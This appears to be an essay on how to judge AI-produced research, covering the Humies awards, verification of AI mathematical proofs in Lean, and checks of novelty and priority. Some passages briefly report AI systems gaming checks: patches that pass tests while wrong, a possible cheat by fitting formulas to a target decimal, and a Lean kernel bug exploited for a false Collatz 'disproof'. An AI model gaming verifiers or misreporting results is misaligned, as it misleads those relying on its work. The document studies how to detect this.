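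**Equation finding.** In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a method that searches for equations, including physical laws, in measurements of moving systems such as pendulums. The work is the last item on Koza's list, which shows no award for it, although Schmidt won one in 2010 for work on a related mathematical problem. Schmidt later founded a company to sell the software, called Eureqa.

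The general technique, symbolic regression, searches for a formula that fits given data or a given function. It became so dominant in genetic programming that someone at the 2011 workshop suggested banning it from the next one. Sipper and Moore call it a major triumph for the field. In 2026 it won the gold award.

The 2018 gold prize went to a wearable monitor that was already in use. It helps doctors adjust drug doses for people with Parkinson's disease, using a model evolved by genetic programming. According to Langdon, the monitor had approval for clinical use in Europe, and three hospitals in England and one in Shanghai used it routinely. The winning team also cited an estimate that it could save Britain's National Health Service more than £84 million a year. That estimate is weaker evidence than the hospitals' decision to use the monitor, because three members of the team were among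 its authors.

### The awards of 2024 to 2026

The Humies gave four awards in each of the last three years.

| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Readable algorithms for outlining structures in biomedical images | Designs for coins | Free-form structural design; placing large blocks on computer chips |
| 2025 | Combining the expertise of many human teams | LLaMEA, in which a language model writes search algorithms | Stimulation patterns for cochlear implants; drug crystals that are easier to press into tablets |
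| 2026 | AutoNumerics-Zero, approximations of mathematical functions | A global record of fossil plankton about 34 million years old | Circuits for a quantum search algorithm; readable programs that control a system from images |

The first finalist to use a language model, in 2023, was a system for writing programs. At least six of the 59 entries from 2023 to 2026 used a language model to write or change programs. Four of these were finalists, including Evolution of Heuristics in 2024 and ShinkaEvolve in 2026, but only LLaMEA won an award. Without the judges' reasoning, we can't tell whether they hold such entries to a different standard.

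The 2026 gold medal went to *AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately uses no language model. Computers cannot calculate the exponential function, eˣ, directly, so they approximate it with basic operations, usually by evaluating a polynomial. The paper describes a search for such approximations that starts from empty programs and makes random changes, such as inserting an operation at a random point. The only mathematics built into the search is addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One of the resulting programs uses ten operations and is accurate to 14 significant figures. Its error is more than a million times smaller than that of any previously known approximation of the same size.

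The gain comes largely from reusing intermediate results. With ten operations, the standard method can evaluate polynomials only up to the fifth power of x. A program that squares a number it has already computed, and then squares the result, reaches much higher powers with the same number of operations.

Real and colleagues claim only new criterion C, so they had to show that the problem was indisputably difficult. They argue that mathematicians have worked on approximating such functions for centuries, but they also say that those mathematicians wanted methods that could reach any accuracy, whereas their own search aims at a fixed one. Much of that history therefore concerns a somewhat different problem. In their favour, they compared their programs with minimax approximations, which already aim for the smallest worst-case error from a formula of a given size. They also proved limits on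 the error of their most important programs, including rounding, so the claim doesn't rest on test points alone.

The entry also differs in the size of its improvement from ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing record, which Lange and colleagues entered under the same criterion. The task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, compared with 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve and 2.634 for the best earlier human solution. ShinkaEvolve needed only about 150 trial programs, but AlphaEvolve had already made most of the small improvement over the human result.

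Awards can lag behind the research. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023), an earlier version of a paper that won gold in 2026, was online in December 2023, two and a half years before the award. In recent years, some of the top awards have also gone to a few experienced teams. Two members of the 2026 team, Esteban Real and Quoc Le, had won gold in 2021 for evolving machine learning algorithms from scratch.

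### Koza's forecast

In 2010 Koza predicted that cheaper computing would bring a growing number of human-competitive results, and more impressive ones. His group had needed runs of about 80 hours to re-create the six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001. He calculated that if computing power kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour computation would take about 48 minutes after one decade and 48 seconds after two. The second figure should be 29 seconds, because he assumed a 10,000-fold speedup over two decades.

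The 48-minute figure is a forecast about hardware, and the awards cannot test it because entrants do not have to report how long their runs took. The prediction of a growing flow is easier to check. The number of awards cannot show growth, because the organisers divide a fixed $10,000 among three or four winners, so the number of entries is a better measure. There were 16 entries in 2018, seven in 2020, when the pandemic moved the conference online, and 20 in 2021. The next four years had 18, 19, 16 and 15, and 2026 had nine.

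That is a decline, at least within the prize. It may overstate the change in the field, because authors have to nominate themselves and the stricter criteria probably discouraged some of them in 2026. But there was no growth before 2026 either, despite the cheaper computing that Koza was counting on. Computing power may not have been the main constraint, because someone still had to find a suitable problem, build a simulator or another way of scoring answers, and persuade specialists that the result was good. The equal tallies of the Parsytec and Pentium systems fit this explanation.

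Koza's prediction of more impressive results is harder to judge because nobody has ranked the winners by importance. AutoNumerics-Zero far outperforms the best human methods, whereas many of the 76 results only matched old patents. But the 2004 antenna went into space, and no winner from 2024 to 2026 has had as clear a test.

The awards also miss results that nobody enters. AlphaEvolve is not among the entries for 2025 or 2026, although it improved on the best known result for 23 mathematical problems. Counted separately, as each lens system was on Koza's list, those results would add almost a third to his total. His forecast would then look much better, but for a different reason. He expected faster computers to make the existing method more productive, while AlphaEvolve also changed the method by having a language model write the variations. Faster computers still played a part, because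 training such a model takes enormous computing power.

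## Checking that the result is correct and answers the question asked

Correctness should be checked first, because a false result needs no further evaluation. The effort this takes depends more on the form of the result than on how hard it was to find. A calculation is enough to check a counterexample, and a program can score a construction such as a matrix or a packing. A general proof needs expert readers or a proof checker. Claims about the physical world have to be tested by experiment, because calculation or proof alone can't verify them.

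### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map, calculated from its partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Near any point where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the whole map is reversible and its inverse is also polynomial.

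On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has no inverse if two different inputs give the same output. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, so the output is the same. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives this output.

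The determinant takes longer to check. It is easy to calculate by hand at the origin, where it is −2, but it has to be −2 everywhere. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which must be zero. He concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map. Checking a given map, however, is routine for computer algebra. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports verifying all the identities in exact fractions, so rounding can't have hidden a small error. A reader who repeats the calculation doesn't need to trust Anthropic, Alpöge or the model.

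The calculation disproves the conjecture in three dimensions. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The result does not settle the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

### Constructions and the programs that score them

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. In August 2026, Liu, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced one with 668 rows, the smallest size for which nobody knew whether one existed. A short program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in seconds. The entries are whole numbers, so the answer is a clear yes or no, whereas whether a packing of shapes passes can depend on how much overlap the program allows.

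Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, built a benchmark of 113 problems, most of them unsolved, that programs can grade. For some problems the program checks whether an object has every required property, and for others whether it beats the best published one. In a third group, the task is to find an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, and the program accepts a formula that matches the decimal to 20 digits, or to as many digits as people have verified.

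Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence that a formula is correct, but two different numbers can agree that far. A model could also cheat by fitting a formula to the decimal value, so the prompt shows at most five significant figures and a language model screens the answers for forbidden shortcuts. Wang and colleagues therefore call the matching formulas "high-confidence conjectures until proven".

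A score can be misleading if the program that checks the results is flawed. The software-repair system that won a Humies gold medal produced patches that passed every test, but most of them were wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that in July 2026 the organisers of another benchmark of open problems removed two problems because the checking programs could miss correct solutions. These programs can also confirm only that an object works, so if no working object exists, no submission will ever pass. The organisers estimate that this is the case for 10–40% of their problems.

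### General proofs and their referees

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and someone has to follow that proof line by line. Nine mathematicians did this for OpenAI's unit-distance proof and wrote an explanation of it. In the second round of First Proof, 30 expert referees assessed 39 submissions without knowing who had produced them. Each submission had two or three referees, who also judged novelty, exposition and citations, which no program checks well. However, the organisers would need to repeat all the refereeing for every new AI system.

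AI systems now produce proofs much faster than referees can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe the same problem on a small scale. They ran groups of agents in six areas of theory and science and estimate that fully reviewing a few weeks' output would take them months.

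Language models can also referee papers, but a report that finds no errors is weak evidence that a paper is correct. Liu describes a number theory manuscript that three leading models reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, an agent from Liu's group that uses one model to propose errors and another to test them, then found an error in it. OSVerify also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

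### What a Lean check settles and what it leaves to people

Thomas Hales led the formal, computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which took about 20 years of human labour. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reports that models now write such proofs quickly. Anthropic's models produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

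If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, and nobody has to read the proof to know it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, that its definitions are right, and that nobody has added an extra axiom.

The last of these is the easiest. A dishonest or careless author could declare the theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three: a form of the axiom of choice, a rule that logically equivalent propositions are equal, and a rule for treating related objects as the same. If the author marked a gap with Lean's placeholder word, "sorry", it appears in the list as an extra axiom.

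The meaning of the statement is harder to check. Suppose someone wants to formalise the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A plausible attempt would be that for every number N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (p − q)² at most 4. In Lean:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
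```

Suppose the twin prime conjecture is written in Lean as the claim that for every N there are two different primes p and q above N with (p − q)² ≤ 4. In ordinary arithmetic this works, because squaring makes the order of p and q irrelevant and two different primes above 2 can't be closer than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so if p and q are natural numbers, Lean gives 11 − 13 the value 0. Now let p be the next prime after N and q the next prime after p. Then p − q is 0, and the statement holds however far apart the two primes are. The proof needs only the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would be right to accept it, but announcing it as a proof of the twin prime conjecture would be wrong.

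A misstatement can also turn a true theorem into a false one. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean would accept a disproof. This is a risk in benchmarks such as Adamczewski and Bloom's, where a model may either prove or disprove each conjecture. For that benchmark, Bloom reviewed every statement that software had translated into Lean.

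Sometimes the original question is too vague to have one correct translation. Erdős problem 741 asks about the "density" of sets of whole numbers, roughly the share of numbers in the set. That share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher, so mathematicians distinguish exact density, which exists only if the share settles toward one value, from upper and lower density. An AI agent disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version with lower density is still open, although the Erdős problems website marks the problem as solved.

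A formal statement can look simple and still be wrong because of an error in the definitions it uses. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that those definitions are right. If one of them described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would then be false and impossible to prove. This argument is weaker for a definition that is too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

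A paper's Lean code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. Buzzard found this in around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main result, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

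The written proof can be wrong even when the formal theorem is the right one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. It released a written proof and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the two don't correspond. A model that only has to satisfy Lean can change the argument as it translates, because Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general, though a specialist can still read and judge a particular statement. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved despite their objection, but a judge should treat the Lean code as the proof and the written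 version as an unchecked account of it.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The proof was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel.

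Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the same false proof. Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as a sign that second checkers add little. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, draws the opposite lesson in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He explains that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that the version of nanoda it passed was a week old. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug.

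They also began to supply checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. A formal proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. A fault in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another language. An error could then get past both versions only if the translation, con-ron, had the same fault.

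Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Kernel bugs are therefore a smaller worry for a judge than misleading statements, which can arise without bad intent.

### The Riemann hypothesis

All of these doubts arose together in November 2026. On the 20th, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points with real part 1/2. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines. It came with a short note but no conventional paper, so referees had almost no prose to read.

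Specialists certified the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, applies the four tests that Buzzard had published nine days earlier. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs individual checks. Together they removed the following doubts.

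| Doubt | Step that removed it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement might not be the Riemann hypothesis | The theorem uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which experts in Lean and number theory have vetted |
| The files might not run | Dozens of people compiled them and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code might prove a lookalike, for instance by redefining a term | Two independent tools matched the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
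| Someone might have altered the library | Sutherland found all 8,322 Mathlib files identical to the official copies |
| The proof might rest on an extra assumption | The list of axioms contained only Lean's standard three |
| The kernel might have a bug | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including con-leche and con-ron |
| Hidden code in the files might fake a verdict | The checkers read an exported copy that cannot run code |

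The statement was the easiest part to trust. Mathlib's definition is one line: for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean still has to assign it a value. The definition also predates the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it as part of a general project on zeta functions.

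The log also records checks that failed to reach a verdict. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland ran a newer con-leche, which accepted it in just over three minutes. Another checker reached its step limit on five files and passed them once he raised the limit. None of these failures was a rejection of the proof, and anyone who reads such a log should distinguish the two.

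Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks of Alpöge's published files on the university's servers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all the files compiled, the proof used only the three standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. These steps largely repeat Sutherland's, which makes an error peculiar to one person's set-up much less likely. Rubinstein also explained why the five theorems in the files express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to the related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

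On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves exactly the same statements. Rubinstein finished checking it the next day, and all six kernels he ran accepted it. By then there was little doubt that the theorem was true. The short version still gives some protection against an undiscovered kernel bug, because a flaw hidden in the original 17 million lines might well not survive a rewrite to less than a hundredth of that length. But it isn't an independent proof, because it reworks the original argument.

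Mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument, still a draft on 22 November, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions. It does not prove these outright and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

### The order of work for a judge

A judge should first state the exact claim in one sentence, including its conditions. "The Jacobian conjecture is false" should become "the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result should be stated as "solutions can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid". Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the equations without such a force. The official prize problem also includes versions with one. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for the equations without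 a force.

A judge should then find out who has checked that sentence. "Checked in Lean" may mean that a specialist compared the formal statement with the claim, or only that the author's code compiled. Buzzard stresses that for many of OpenAI's October results nobody had yet done the full set of tests, although he has no reason to expect failures. If the proof is in ordinary prose, the judge should look for named readers who followed all of it, since a mathematician may endorse a general approach without checking the details.

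The judge should then find out whether the checker was independent of the system that produced the result. Independence matters most when the verdict is favourable. A reader can examine a reported error regardless of who found it, but if a model from the same company finds no errors, it may share the blind spots of the system that wrote the proof.

The Riemann proof does not fully meet this standard. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude also wrote con-leche. But the results came from proof-checking programs that give the same answer whoever runs them, and Sutherland and Rubinstein published what others need to repeat the runs. Another programmer, Chris Bailey, wrote Nanoda, and Lean's official kernel predates the models. The Riemann hypothesis would still be unproved only if all those programs had wrongly accepted the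 same proof.

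## Checking whether the result was already known

Genetic programming could earn credit for re-creating Campbell's filter because it had no patents to copy. A language model, however, has usually trained on much of the public web, including journal articles, blog posts and old exam papers. If its result matches a known one, that counts against calling the result a discovery, unless someone can show that the model worked independently of the earlier source.

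### The October 2025 episode

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on the Erdős problems website, which looked too easy to still be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to an existing solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions in the literature to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

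The claim became stronger as OpenAI staff repeated it on social media. Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". "Found solutions" could mean the model had looked them up, but most readers would take "previously unsolved" to mean it had worked them out.

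Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised.

Bloom's list of Erdős problems had always lagged behind the literature. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before the AI claims began, the status of 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier.

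Two months after the retraction, the same thing happened to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price. They used GPT-5.2 to produce a proof for problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. Barreto posted the proof on Christmas morning and said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

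Finding lost solutions is still useful work. In October Bloom wrote that GPT-5's skill at searching the literature was impressive enough without exaggeration. According to The Decoder, Tao at the time saw time-consuming tasks such as literature search as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. By February 2026 AI tools had helped to mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by finding existing solutions. Reports of such finds should be accurate and credit both the people who solved the problem and the tool that located their work, as in "GPT-5 found that Erdős and Newman had answered this question in 1977".

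### Problem 397 and the evidence for independence

Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose half of an even number of objects. The first few are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of these numbers to be equal when no number appears twice. For example, 20 × 70 × the 50th coefficient equals 6 × 924 × the 49th. A short formula gives one such equation for every whole number from 3 upwards, so the answer is no.

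Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia found this formula in December 2025. In January Neel Somani obtained the same counterexample with GPT-5.2 Pro, and Harvey (2026), in *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, presented the problem as one that had stumped mathematicians for decades. By early February people had recognised it as the question from China's 2012 selection test, a problem that one user of a forum about such tests had called "too easy".

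Two systems from different companies produced the same formula, but this is weak evidence that either worked it out, since both probably trained on the same public web pages. Feng and colleagues read the log of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it took the solution from an earlier source. They classify the result as an independent rediscovery, but concede that the model could have learned the solution in training, which they couldn't rule out by reading the log.

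A known date can give stronger evidence. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) describes a test based on a recent paper about gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. That paper studied how large the steps can be if each step must improve the function by no more than the step before. Its first version proved that any step up to 1/L meets this condition, where L measures how fast the slope can change, and that steps above 1.75/L do not. A later version proved that every step up to 1.75/L meets it.

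Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the bound. In about 17 minutes it produced a correct proof for steps up to 1.5/L. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, and Bubeck confirmed from the log that the model hadn't searched the web. The proof also differed from the one in the later version, and copying that version would presumably have given 1.75/L. This is good evidence of independent work, but it is one trial by an employee of the company that made the model, and the first version had already supplied the question and a method.

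Outside mathematics, the evidence is often less clear. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz showed GPT-5 Pro unpublished measurements of immune cells and asked it to suggest follow-up experiments. One of its suggestions was an experiment his laboratory had already done, and it predicted the result correctly. But the laboratory had described the experiment in a preprint, so Unutmaz acknowledges that the model may have had access to the result. Critics have raised a similar doubt about a hypothesis from Google's AI co-scientist.

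Even when a problem is deliberately kept private, part of its solution can already be online. Before publishing the ten problems of First Proof, the organisers tested them on language models to check that the answers weren't in the training data. Within days of publication, someone found a partial proof of one of them in a web archive. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer, who wrote the proof, had forgotten that it was once on his website.

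An AI model may have been exposed to ideas that were never published. After OpenAI announced results on ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their unpublished work, according to Liu. A literature search can't settle that kind of dispute, so OpenAI would have to disclose what the model was trained on or had access to.

### How new is a new result?

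Three degrees of novelty cover most cases, and a report should make clear which one applies.

**The same result is already in print**, as with Problem 397. A fair report would state that the model re-derived a known result, cite the source, and give the evidence that the model hadn't seen it. If that evidence is missing, the report should say so. The original authors keep priority either way.

An AI system can also find a new proof of a theorem that was already known. In January 2026 Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, a 1980 question in number theory. A commenter on the website then noticed that the answer followed almost immediately from an old theorem by Claude Ambrose Rogers, which few papers cite and which doesn't seem to be available online. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao judged the model's proof "rather different" from earlier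 ones. The result is best described as a new proof of a known theorem, and copying is unlikely because the earlier source is so obscure.

**A very similar result exists, proved by a similar method.** Barreto and Price's next success was problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. Tao wrote that, to the best of anyone's knowledge, the result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto says the argument closely follows earlier human work, and Feng and colleagues trace the inspiration to the number theorist Carl Pomerance. A fair report would call this a new theorem proved by adapting Pomerance's method, because leaving out his name would make the model look more inventive than it was.

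**Known methods appear in a new combination.** Problem 652 is a simple case. It concerns n points in the plane, ranked by how many different distances separate each point from the others. The kth-lowest count is at least some multiple of √n, and Erdős asked whether that multiple must grow without limit as k increases.

Aletheia's proof draws circles around each of the first k points, one for every distance from that point to another. Each remaining point lies on k of these circles. A theorem that János Pach and Micha Sharir published in 1998 limits how often points can lie on circles, so there must be many circles, and therefore many distances. The multiple grows at least as fast as the fourth root of k.

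This answer was apparently new, but it follows quickly from the 1998 theorem. A report should say both and cite the theorem correctly. Aletheia cited a 1992 result, with the wrong exponents, that Feng and colleagues couldn't find, and they had to replace it with the real one. Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, do this well. They describe their internal model's proof about prime numbers, which settles problem 1141, as a short deduction from a theorem by Paul Pollack.

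A new combination of known methods can also be a major advance. OpenAI's unit-distance proof used existing tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to that problem before.

### Searching for earlier work

Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. It correctly answered the intended question for 13 of them. It found five of these solutions in the literature, and people later found earlier solutions to another four problems. The remaining four solutions seemed to be new, although two solved only part of the problem. The team had once counted nine as new, but the number fell as the team, outside experts and then the public found earlier work. None of the nine was dropped because of a mathematical error. Checking for earlier work and whether each solution answered the intended question took longer than any other part of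 the project.

A judge should start by searching for the statement in several forms, including more general theorems that contain it as a special case. It is also worth having a language model with web access search, since ChatGPT found papers that Bloom had missed. The judge should ask the model to find earlier solutions, because a model asked only to confirm that a result is new can stop searching too early.

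The next search is for the method. In its solution to part of problem 935, Aletheia used a classical equation, x² − 8y² = 1, to produce consecutive numbers such as 8 and 9, in which every prime factor occurs at least twice. After the paper appeared, a reader, Wouter van Doorn, noticed that this part was almost identical to a question in problem 367, and he had posted the same construction on that problem's page in November 2025. A search for the construction would have been more likely to find his comment than a search for the wording of problem 935.

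Feng and colleagues first classed this result as new. They then confirmed from the logs that Aletheia had not opened van Doorn's page, and his comment was more recent than the model's training data. They reclassified the result as an independent rediscovery. The evidence for independence is about as strong as it can be, but the result still isn't new.

An earlier solution often doesn't mention the problem it solves. The mathematician Marshall Hall gave a counterexample to Erdős problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Problem 1089 is to find how many points in a space of many dimensions guarantee a given number of different distances. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Scientific American credits Google's Gemini with finding that remark, but Feng and colleagues say that their human experts found it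 after Aletheia had written its own solution. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, though it repeatedly mentioned a sequel by the Bannais. Feng and colleagues think its solution is a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without credit.

Specialists can find what a search engine can't, such as a theorem that appears only in print or a fact that everyone in a field knows but nobody has written up. They should see the proof as well as the statement, because they may recognise the technique. Feng and colleagues learned that some of their apparently new results were already known when they sent the solutions privately to outside experts before publication.

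After that, the judge has to wait for other people to look for an earlier solution. A reader corrected the claim about problem 333 within hours, while the Chinese test question took weeks to surface. Until enough people have looked, anyone announcing a result should say that they know of no earlier solution, as Barreto did. Even then, the lack of a known earlier solution is weak evidence that the result is new if few people care about the problem. Feng and colleagues think that people may well have found the remaining "new" solutions years ago and not bothered to publish them. The evidence is much stronger for a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, because number theorists would have known if someone had proved it before 2026.

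### Automated novelty checks

Systems that generate research ideas automatically usually include a novelty check, a program that compares each idea with existing papers to select which ideas to pursue. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested seven of these checks in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) and built their own, ClaimNov. Each check received a short research proposal and the titles and abstracts of earlier papers.

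The team needed proposals whose novelty it already knew. For the old ideas, it had a language model rewrite each of several recent machine learning papers as four proposals, from a light rewording to a complete reorganisation. It tested the program on these proposals with the original paper on the list, when the program should reject them, and with the paper removed, when it should accept them. For the new ideas, a language model generated proposals from papers published in 2025, and the team kept 400 that contained something researchers later published but that was not in the earlier papers. A good check should accept these.

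| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | New ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ARC, which compares wording | 85 | 0 | 0% |
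| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues caught every disguised paper, but only because it rejected almost everything. ScholarEval accepted everything, although Liu and colleagues had to choose its pass mark, as they did for ResearchAgent and version 2 of The AI Scientist. Only ClaimNov and CoI-Agent did well on both kinds of proposal, and the difference between them was not statistically reliable on these tests.

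ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three claims on average, finds similar claims in earlier papers, and has a language model rate how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A stronger model then reads all the ratings and judges the proposal as a whole. When that model saw the closest abstracts instead of the ratings, it rejected 11.8% of the new ideas, up from 1.5%. A stricter rule, which rejected any proposal with at least one known central claim, caught all 380 disguised papers but also rejected 56.8% of the new ideas. Most good research includes something already known, so a judge should ask which claims are new.

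In another test, the team inserted one contribution from an earlier paper into each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov accepted 91 of the proposals, and CoI-Agent accepted 76. But ClaimNov ranked the source paper first for only 25, while an ordinary keyword search did so for 74. A keyword search is therefore still better for finding whom to credit.

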